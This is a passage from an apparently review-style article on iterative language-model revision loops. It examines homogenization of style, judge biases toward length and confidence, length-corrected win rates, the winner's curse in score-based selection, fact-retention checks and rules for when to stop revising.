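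A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Keeping a record across stories worked better. In one setup, a reviewer checked each name against a database of names already used and sent the story back if any was too common, for up to three rounds of revision. That brought SR down to 1.0%. In another, a program used a running count to choose among the model's suggested names, and SR fell to 0.4%. A judge in an ordinary revision loop has no such record and sees only one draft, so it can't detect that forty earlier stories also used the name Hemlock.

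### Evidence from repeated rounds

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single generations, in which a model writes a story or an email once and researchers compare the results. It shows that models have stock phrases, but it doesn't show that each round of revision adds more. Nobody appears to have published a count of stock phrases after each round of a revision loop, though a few experiments have tracked related changes.

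*A Ship of Theseus* (2023), one of the earliest studies of repeated paraphrasing, paraphrased texts three times, and some of them seven times, and then had a classifier guess the author. Paraphrasing with a language model pulled the style toward that of a particular model. Even when the classifier could not choose the paraphrasing model, it tended to pick another language model.

*From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) measured convergence more directly, using computer code. A model revised three variants of the same code for readability over five rounds. One variant had meaningless names and another had no comments. The variants grew more alike until every pair had a similarity of about 0.87. This is homogenization in the strict sense, but because the variants began as the same program, the model was mostly undoing differences the researchers had introduced.

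Over many rounds, vocabulary can also keep growing while meaning changes less and less. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. New words kept appearing until the end, but the meaning of the conversation soon stopped moving away from where it had started. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely. The same slowdown occurred when a single model continued from its own earlier output. These were conversations rather than revisions, so the study is relevant here mainly because it shows that counting only distinct words can make text seem to be growing more varied when its meaning is not.

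### Eighty-six essays that moved the same way

The best comparison between human and model revision comes from the student essays on self-driving cars. Three models revised these essays with the same expert comments that the students used. Abdulhai and colleagues asked the models for general revisions, minimal edits, and versions that only corrected the grammar, completed the essay or expanded its ideas.

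The researchers embedded every draft and plotted the embeddings on the two axes that captured the most variation among essays. They drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were longer, nearly parallel, and ended in an area of the plot with no human essays. All three models moved essays in the same direction, GPT-5 mini the furthest and Claude Haiku the least. Requests to complete or expand an essay caused the largest shifts, but requests for minimal edits or grammar corrections also caused considerable shifts.

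A second measure compared word frequencies. Jensen–Shannon divergence builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence D:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), with M = ½ (P + Q)

Here P and Q are the word frequencies of the draft and its revision, and M is their average. The result is 0 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions, and rises as they differ more. The students' revisions mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's were above 0.7.

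In one example, a grammar correction reversed a student's reasoning. The student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Under the grammar prompt, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which no longer supports the conclusion. It still concluded that America is not ready, but dropped the student's "perhaps".

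The models received the expert's comments even when the prompt asked only for grammar edits, and some of those comments called for changes in content. A model that followed both the prompt and the comments would therefore change more than grammar. But the comments can't fully explain the extra changes, because the models changed the essays' emotional language even more when they didn't receive the comments.

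Essays can move in the same direction without becoming more alike. If every essay shifted by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between them would not change, just as the judge in the toy model lengthened two drafts without closing the gap between them. Abdulhai and colleagues do describe the revised essays as less diverse, but a shared direction alone would not establish that.

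Their experiment with 100 people writing about money and happiness gives clearer evidence of clustering. Essays by people who had the chatbot write much of the text formed a tight group, away from the human essays. They also took a neutral position 69% more often than essays by people who had no chatbot. Essays by people who used the chatbot lightly, for information or advice, were spread about as widely as those written without one. Participants chose how much to rely on the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start.

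When a model only rewords what people have already decided to say, their ideas may hardly converge. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measured how often two reviewers of the same scientific paper make the same points, using a model to rewrite pairs of reviews from before ChatGPT. Polishing the language did not clearly raise the overlap in points, and rewriting each review from an outline raised it by only 0.9 percentage points at the AI conference that supplied most of the papers. The essay experiment gave the models more freedom, and an editor can shift the conclusion of an argumentative essay.

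### A person at one stage of the chain

If the loss of variety depends on who supplies the ideas, the stage at which a person works should matter. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested this with 333 people and 427 short stories. Each story went through a plan, a first draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo handled each of these six stages, with instructions to make the story as creative as possible.

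Four outside readers rated each story's creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written it. For diversity, the researchers compared embeddings:

diversity = 1 − average similarity to other stories

where the other stories answered the same prompt, came from the same kind of chain and had reached the same stage. Creativity is therefore a property of one story, and diversity depends on the whole set.

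All-AI chains scored higher than all-human chains for creativity (5.10 compared with 4.35) but lower for diversity (0.19 compared with 0.53). In two separate AI chains, the story was about a researcher for whom a conscious AI makes up for the loss of his daughter. In two human chains with the same prompt, one story was about an AI that is happy to become conscious, and the other was about scientists who dread an AI becoming conscious.

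The round-by-round figures don't show AI revision making stories more alike. Between the first draft and the second revision, the diversity score of the all-AI stories rose slightly, by 0.024, while that of the all-human stories fell by 0.11. The AI stories had little variety to lose because their first drafts were already so similar. An analysis by another model found that the AI stages mostly paraphrased and elaborated, while people more often cut or transformed parts of the story. New wording can raise the diversity score even when the plot stays the same.

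The fall among the human stories also shows that shared taste or a shared task can make texts converge without any AI. One person's draft, about a young man asleep on a bench, had little to do with the prompt. The next person turned the scene into an AI's first moments of awareness. The story ended up closer to the prompt, and its creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

In the other chains, people handled one kind of stage and the AI did the rest:

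| What people did | Diversity of final stories | Change since first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Planned the story | 0.358 | −0.04 |
| Wrote the first draft | 0.278 | −0.076 |
| Reviewed both drafts | 0.214 | small rise |
| Made both revisions | 0.401 | +0.23 |

Chains with human reviewers were about as varied as all-AI chains, with no statistically significant difference at any stage. A reviewer's comment changes a story only if the reviser acts on it, and the reviser still chooses the words and events. Human revisers added the most variety, partly because no AI rewrote the text after them, but their final stories had the lowest average creativity score, at 4.54.

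Stories that began with a human plan and stories that began with a human draft were about equally diverse before any revision. After two rounds of AI revision, the ones with human plans were clearly more diverse. An unusual plot apparently survives rewriting better than unusual prose does. Both groups lost variety during AI revision, while the all-AI stories gained a little, as one would expect if the reviser moved stories toward a certain level of variety whether they started above or below it.

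Each kind of chain had only about 24 examples, built on four prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo is an old model. None of the four mixed arrangements differed reliably from the all-AI chains in creativity, but the evidence for differences in diversity is much stronger.

Having a person edit at the end restores only part of the variety. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters until they sounded like their own writing. The same people wrote other texts without help. An embedding model built to recognize authors by their style then compared texts by different people. The edited texts were more varied than the AI drafts (by 0.69 standard deviations) but much less varied than the unassisted ones (by 1.42).

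On average, an edited text was closer in style to other people's edited texts than to its own author's unassisted writing. Some of that distance may come from differences between the tasks, since nobody wrote the same kind of text both with and without assistance. The writers noticed no loss of personal voice. Their edits were individual, such as British spellings or religious language in a eulogy, but they left largely the same features unchanged.

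### Better texts in a poorer collection

In Li and colleagues' experiment, readers rated the AI stories higher, but the stories were also more alike. These results are compatible. Suppose five students write stories with different plots, and readers rate each one 4 out of 7. Each student then asks a model to revise their story. Readers now rate each story 5, but all five are about a grieving researcher, so the set is duller to read.

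Homogenization alone therefore doesn't show that any one text got worse. When a spelling checker corrects a word misspelled in only one of two texts, it improves that text and makes the two more alike. Fault reports and radiology reports benefit from a common format because readers know where to look. Conversely, drafts that wander off the subject, as the one about the man on the bench did, can produce a high diversity score.

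How much variety is worth depends on what the collection is for. Li and colleagues expressed this as a weighted sum:

U = u × Z_div + (1 − u) × Z_cre

Z_div and Z_cre are diversity and creativity on a common scale, and u is the weight on diversity. Among the four mixed arrangements, the one with human reviewers scored best when u was below about 0.2, the one with human planners between 0.2 and 0.5, and the one with human revisers above 0.5. The exact boundaries depend on small differences in creativity that could be due to chance, but the order makes sense, because leaving most of the writing to the AI suits someone who wants a single good story but not someone who is putting together an anthology.

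When one person reads many texts, the value of each depends partly on the others. Guests at a wedding hear one set of vows and may be moved by a phrase that thousands of other couples have used. But an admissions officer reads hundreds of essays, and the fiftieth closing reflection that begins with "looking back" helps its author less than the first did. Researchers will miss this effect if they show people one pair of drafts at a time and ask which is better, however carefully those people read.

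## How to tell stylistic drift from genuine improvement

A genuine gain makes a text serve its intended readers and purpose better, so anyone testing for one has to name those readers and that purpose, preferably before seeing the revised draft. If U stands for how well a text serves those readers, the gain over T rounds is

G = U(y_T) − U(y₀)

where y₀ is the first draft and y_T the last. A loop reports a different quantity, the rise in its judge's score, and the two can differ in size and even in sign.

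Style counts toward U. A memo that states the time saving in its first line instead of its third is more useful to a council member, even though the facts are the same.

Ratings may also depend on who the readers are. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026), 100 finance and business professionals rated short company briefs before and after an AI revision. On a ten-point scale, the version revised with experts' comments scored 0.53 points higher than the original when the subject was relevant to the rater's job, and 0.29 points higher when it wasn't. That contrast could be due to chance, but it is a reason to recruit the intended readers as raters.

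### Where the sceptic's argument goes wrong

A sceptic might argue that nothing improved, and that the scores rose only because the drafts became longer and more confident, which the judge favors.

The premises are often true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a score can rise for several reasons at once. As a rough sum,

score gain = genuine gain + taste + history + luck

Taste means points for features that the judge favors but that don't help readers. History means points the judge adds because it has seen the earlier drafts and its own advice. Luck means points from scoring errors that happened to raise the score of the draft the loop kept.

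Suppose a score rises by 2 points. If taste, history and luck together added 0.8 points, the text improved by 1.2. If they added 2.5, it got worse by 0.5. A sceptic who says the text didn't improve is right only if they added at least 2 points. In the essay experiment, GPT-3.5's essays had gotten worse by the last round, while GPT-4's improved by less than its scores did.

The same edit can also both shift the style and improve the text. The table-tennis reply in *Self-Refine* grew by 20 words, and many of the added words were useful. DeepSeek-V3's translations drifted in style, but professional translators still found them more fluent. The sceptic is right that a rising score is weak evidence of improvement when the judge favors whatever grew. Further evidence has to come from tests that remove or estimate the effects of factors other than quality on the score.

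### Outside judges and blind readers

An outside judge doesn't see the loop's history, so that history can't raise its scores. In the essay experiment, switching to a fresh copy of the same model brought the scores back close to the human ones. But a fresh copy has the same preferences as the original. A model from another developer is a better choice, though it may share those preferences too, since four of the five judges Soumik tested strongly preferred markdown. If several outside judges agree that a text improved, the gain probably isn't a quirk of one judge, but it could still reflect a shared preference.

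The most direct test is to show human readers the drafts without labels and in random order, so they don't know which came first, and ask a question about the text's purpose, such as which version they would rather have before a vote on bus lanes. Including a third draft, made by neutral rewriting over the same number of rounds, would also show how much the judge contributed.

A small panel often can't show which draft readers in general prefer. If 18 of 30 readers prefer the revised draft, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 78%, so most readers might still prefer the original. If 120 of 200 prefer it, the interval is about 53% to 67%, which is entirely above 50%.

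Blind readers also miss some faults. They can't tell that an anecdote is invented or that a warning has disappeared unless they can check the draft against its source. They also won't notice that a phrase is stock if they read only one pair of drafts.

### Taking length out of the score

When a judge is known to like long texts, statistics can estimate how often the revised text would win if both texts were equally long. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They fitted a regression of the form

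P(win) = σ(m + φ · tanh(ΔL / sd) + i)

Here σ is the logistic function, m is the model's advantage over the baseline, and i adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, sd is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much the extra length helps. The tanh function flattens out, so once one answer is much longer than the other, further words have little effect. The researchers get the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero and recalculating.

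The terms inside the brackets add up in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of winning. Suppose that revised drafts win 70% of comparisons with the originals. Leaving the instruction term aside,

ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

If the regression attributes 0.50 of this to length, 0.35 remains, and

1 / (1 + e^(−0.35)) = 59%

Length explains more than half of the advantage in this invented case, but the revised drafts still win more often than they lose.

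Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
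| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

Changing one sentence in GPT-4 Turbo's prompt could shift its win rate from 23% to 64%, and the correction removed most of that difference. The corrected model ranking also matched people's votes on Chatbot Arena slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94, though that improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

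For Claude 2.1, a 12-point gap between the concise and detailed answers remained after the correction. The regression may not have removed all of the bias, or the detailed answers may really have been better. The win rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

The correction can also remove too much, because it discounts everything that comes with length, including useful content. Suppose half of the 0.50 in the example came from facts that readers needed and that took extra words to state. Then only 0.25 should be subtracted, and the fair win rate is nearly 65%, not 59%. The regression can't make this distinction because its only inputs are word counts and verdicts. The corrected figure is therefore likely to be too low for a loop that adds evidence.

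The regression also requires a mix of pairs, including some in which the revised draft is much longer than the first, some in which it is slightly longer and some in which it is shorter. If the first drafts are all of similar length and a revision loop makes each one about 40% longer, no calculation can separate the effect of length from the effect of revision. Adding versions that a model has revised under a strict word limit would provide the missing variation.

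A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting a model's answers short wherever they were poor, so that the regression attributed the losses to brevity. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large length effects to prevent this.

### Rewriting a text twice

Regression works for length because length is easy to count. For formality or confidence, researchers can have a model rewrite the text to alter that feature and see how the score changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* why one rewrite isn't enough.

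In their example, someone wants to know whether a judge rewards positive reviews. Comparing the average scores of existing positive and negative reviews is unreliable, because the negative ones may also contain more typos. Having a model rewrite each negative review as a positive one creates a new problem, because GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos as it rewrites. The score then rises partly because the spelling improved.

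The solution is the same as for the matched pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues: a second rewrite, back to the original sentiment, takes the original's place in the comparison. For a text y that lacks the feature, the estimated effect is

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

where R is the score, Re(y, 1) is y rewritten to have the feature, and Re(·, 0) removes it again. For a text that already has the feature, the order is reversed.

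Here is how that works for formality, with invented scores:

| Version | Style | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Casual | Yes | 6.0 |
| First rewrite | Formal | No | 7.5 |
| Second rewrite | Casual | No | 7.0 |

The two rewrites' scores differ by 0.5 points. This is a better estimate of what the judge gives for formality than the 1.5-point difference from the original, because neither rewrite has typos. The other point in that larger difference came from the corrected spelling.

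Rewriting has side effects large enough to change a reward model's scores. When Reber and colleagues had texts rewritten to the opposite sentiment and then back, the scores did not return to their original values.

The method gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold. First, the side effects of a rewrite must not depend on its direction. If a model corrects typos when it makes a text formal but puts some back when it makes the text casual, this assumption fails and the estimate again includes the effect of spelling. Second, the side effects must add the same number of points whether or not the text has the feature. This assumption fails if the judge penalizes typos more in formal prose.

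The effect of adding a feature to texts that lack it can also differ from the effect of removing it from texts that have it. Revision loops mostly add polish, so the effect of adding is the relevant one.

Suppose a revision loop makes casual drafts formal and raises their scores by 2 points. If formality alone adds 0.5 points, something else must explain the other 1.5. That could be better quality, but it could also be confidence, stock phrasing or another feature that nobody has tested. The 0.5 points from formality aren't necessarily bias, since readers may want the formal version.

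### Checking for lost and invented facts

A reader can enjoy a text that has lost its most important fact. To catch this, an evaluator can list the claims in the first draft, look for each one in the last draft, and then check every claim in the last draft against the source. This gives two figures:

kept = original claims still present / claims in the original

supported = claims with support in the source / claims in the revision

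The bus-lane memo made five claims: the trip got shorter, the saving was about four minutes, the finding was uncertain, the timing lasted two weeks, and the weather might explain the result. The first revision kept four of them. The second kept two, counting the four-minute saving even though it dropped the word "about". It also added two unsupported claims, that the saving applied to every trip and that the results showed the vital role of transit infrastructure. The second revision therefore kept 40% of the memo's claims, and only half of its own four claims had support.

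These percentages give every claim equal weight, though claims are rarely equally important. Losing a claim can also improve a text. In the study by Ling and colleagues, one 1,643-word answer digressed into corporate vision, and a revision cut it to 478 words that stayed on the question. The evaluator should therefore mark which claims readers need before revision starts.

A checklist written in advance does something similar for requirements. In Lee and colleagues' test, each problem had an average of 9.9 yes-or-no items. Experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 items and found 96.1% appropriate. Because the list is fixed, it can't shift toward the reviser's style between rounds, although a model still decides whether an answer meets each item.

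Losses and gains need to be counted separately because a net figure hides how much changed in each direction. Between its second and third attempts, DeepSeek-R1 changed 19.1% of its responses from correct to incorrect and 8.1% from incorrect to correct, a net fall of 11 points.

### The luck of the best score

Even an unbiased judge's scores will overstate progress if they vary by chance and the loop keeps the highest-scoring draft. This selection favors drafts that the judge happened to score too high, as well as drafts that are better.

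Suppose that four drafts are equally good and that the judge's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the four will score about 0.5 points above its true quality on average. With 16 drafts, the excess is about 0.9. More generally, if the drafts' true quality has standard deviation s and the errors are independent with standard deviation e, the average overstatement is

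(1 − h²) · κ · √(s² + e²), with h² = s² / (s² + e²)

where κ depends on the number of drafts and is 1.03 for four. If quality varies as much as the errors do, h² is one half, so half of the winner's apparent lead over the average draft is real.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops that revise instructions. A small Qwen model started with an instruction for a task, such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic, and wrote four new versions of the instruction in each of 20 rounds. The loop scored them on a fixed set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang separately measured accuracy on 600 items not used for selection.

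When the loop selected on 16 items, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In the bank task with 16 items, the loop's score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Their remedy is a small audit at the end of the run, in which the evaluator scores only the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items the loop has never used. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that the 16-item loop used to choose among candidates. Each cell in the table gives the average overstatement, then the typical (root-mean-square) error, both in percentage points.

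| Estimate of the gain | Loop with 16 items | Loop with 64 items | Loop with 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | +10.8 / 15.5 | +6.1 / 9.0 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
| Audit with 16 new items | 0.0 / 10.7 | −0.3 / 11.9 | +0.1 / 12.3 |
| Audit with 64 new items | 0.0 / 5.7 | −0.1 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 |
| Average real gain | 6.2 | 9.6 | 14.2 |

The 64-item audit removes the average bias, but any single audit result is still off by about 6 points, as much as the average gain in the 16-item loops. Measuring a gain of a few points reliably would take several hundred items. When the loop had already selected on 256 items, its own score was slightly biased but still more accurate than the audit.

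These tasks have right answers, so the experiment separates the effect of luck from the effect of the judge's taste. With prose, taste also affects the scores, and an audit by the same judge would not remove that effect. For a system that revises many texts, the equivalent of the audit is a test on texts nobody used while tuning it. For a single essay, it is to have new readers score only the first draft and the chosen one.

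### Four published gains

The GPT-5.5 abstracts in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* pass only some of these tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, first and tenth versions of ten abstracts and preferred the tenth every time. Random choices would produce that result about once in 59,000 attempts, so the preference is very unlikely to be chance. Gemini was an outside judge and the loop didn't select drafts by score, so neither history nor lucky selection explains the preference.

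The result may still reflect Gemini's taste, since no people rated the abstracts. Gemini may also have favored whichever version came last, since the study doesn't mention shuffling the three. It gave every version full marks for technical accuracy, which is plausible after such light editing but doesn't show that it would have detected an error. The abstracts may well have improved, and a few machine learning researchers could have determined whether they did by reading the versions blind.

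*Refine-n-Judge*, in which one model both revises and judges, reports one gain that anyone can check without relying on a judge's taste, as with exact word counts. On a test that asked for the acronym of a title, 81.2% of the refined answers were correct, compared with 74.8% of the answers the model wrote in one attempt. A simple rule that takes the first letter of each word was correct 62.4% of the time.

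The system's larger gains do depend on judges. GPT-4 chose a refined answer over the best of ten fresh attempts 98.4% of the time. It didn't steer the revisions, so earlier involvement can't explain the result, but the published comparison doesn't correct for style. In another experiment, four judges compared models trained on the refined answers with models trained on the originals. For the smaller of two models, the judge from the Llama family, which the study also used for refining, chose the version trained on refined answers 69.3% of the time. The other three chose it 61.6% to 64.2% of the time. The preference therefore isn't confined to one family, although its size may depend partly on the judge.

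Human ratings can be less informative than they appear. In *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model wrote science fiction stories, commented on one another's drafts and revised their own without seeing the others' revisions. GPT-4o scored the stories from 0 to 5. With a small Llama model as the writer, the revised stories averaged 4.00 for their treatment of ethical themes, compared with 3.40 for stories written in one attempt. Average scores on the other four criteria were 0.36 to 0.55 higher.

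Nine students scored the stories from the full method, and their averages were within 0.04 of GPT-4o's on every criterion. Their scores for individual stories correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.61 and 0.69. This agreement supports GPT-4o's scores for the final stories. But the students didn't score the stories written in one attempt, so their ratings can't show whether GPT-4o scored those too low and therefore overstated how much the method improved them.

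The scores of the one-attempt stories also varied much more, with standard deviations above 1.1 versus about 0.3 or less. Perhaps a minority of them failed badly and the method mainly prevented such failures, which would be a genuine gain but a different one from improving the typical story.

The finance study by Ling and colleagues has the strongest design of the four. In a first survey, professionals compared AI answers to questions about companies and wrote comments on them. A model then revised the answers, using either the comments or only the record of which answer had won the vote. For 50 of the questions, 100 new professionals rated the winning original and both revisions without knowing which was which. The originals averaged 6.87 out of 10, the revisions based on comments 7.33 and those based on votes 7.29. Both gains were statistically significant, but the difference between the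 two methods was not.

The average rating rose by less than half a point, but the change varied widely with the quality of the original. The original had the highest average rating on 18 of the 50 questions. The weakest originals gained up to 4 points, those rated around 7 or 8 changed little, and those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Ling and colleagues attribute the losses to unnecessary restructuring that made specific answers vaguer, and they recommend revising only drafts below a quality threshold.

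Part of this pattern could be an artifact. The gain is the revision's rating minus the original's, so an original that gets a luckily high rating also gets an unluckily low gain. Between the original's rating and the gain, the study found a correlation of −0.90. But if the ratings of originals and revisions were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, that correlation would already be

−1 / √2 = −0.71

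A fairer analysis would use half the raters to sort the originals into weak and strong, and the other half to measure the gains. The artifact doesn't affect the average improvement, which includes all 50 questions.

Hu and Tang measured real gains on separate items, so their results support the recommendation without this problem. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, a newer Qwen model gained 37 to 39 points on one task and 13 to 15 on another. A competent starting instruction leaves less to improve but doesn't make the scores less noisy. Starting from one, the same loop gained no more than 4.6 points on average on either task. With 16 selection items, it reported gains of 14.8 and 11.7 points, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2.

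### When to stop

The easiest stopping rule is based on the size of the edits. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* proposes ending the loop once the text reaches an approximate fixed point. This saves computation and needs no judge, but it detects only that the text has nearly stopped changing. A text with a false claim in every paragraph will pass if the reviser leaves those claims alone.

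The same study's scores show that the rule is a poor measure of quality. At temperature zero, most abstracts would have met the rule within two or three rounds, yet Gemini preferred the tenth version to the first revision in every case. If Gemini was right, the rule would have ended revision before some small but worthwhile changes. But Gemini may have been wrong, so its preference alone doesn't show that the abstracts improved.

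The rule of stopping when edits become small can also fail to end a loop that makes no progress. If the drafts alternate between two substantially different wordings, the edits never become small. Comparing each draft with the one two rounds earlier would catch this.

Another option is to stop when the judge no longer prefers the new draft, as in *Refine-n-Judge*. The study tested how reliable that decision is by repeating the comparisons with the answers in random order. The judge always chose the first revision over the original again. By the fourth revision, the repeated judgments matched the earlier ones 80% of the time. For the comparison that ended the loop, they matched close to 50% of the time, no better than chance.

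Suppose all further drafts are equally good. If each verdict is a coin flip, the loop accepts one more revision on average before it stops. If the judge picks the newer draft 70% of the time because it is longer, the average is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. The judge's bias toward length therefore keeps the loop running longer after the content has stopped improving.

Letting the reviser decide when to stop works no better. In tests by Lee and colleagues, models could end their own revision, and on average they stopped between the third and fourth turns. Even the best model's answers met every checklist item less than a third of the time.

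A fixed limit on revision rounds is cruder but harder to distort. Li, Song and colleagues chose three rounds because most of GPT-4o's scores peaked there, although scores on two of the five criteria rose slightly until the fourth round and then fell. Their choice was based on one judge, one small model and stories of about 300 words, so three rounds isn't a general rule.

Under a better rule, revision would start only if the draft fails to meet one of its readers' requirements, and would end once the draft meets them all. A new version would replace the old one only if it keeps the claims marked as necessary, adds no unsupported claims, and wins a blind comparison by a larger margin than chance would explain.
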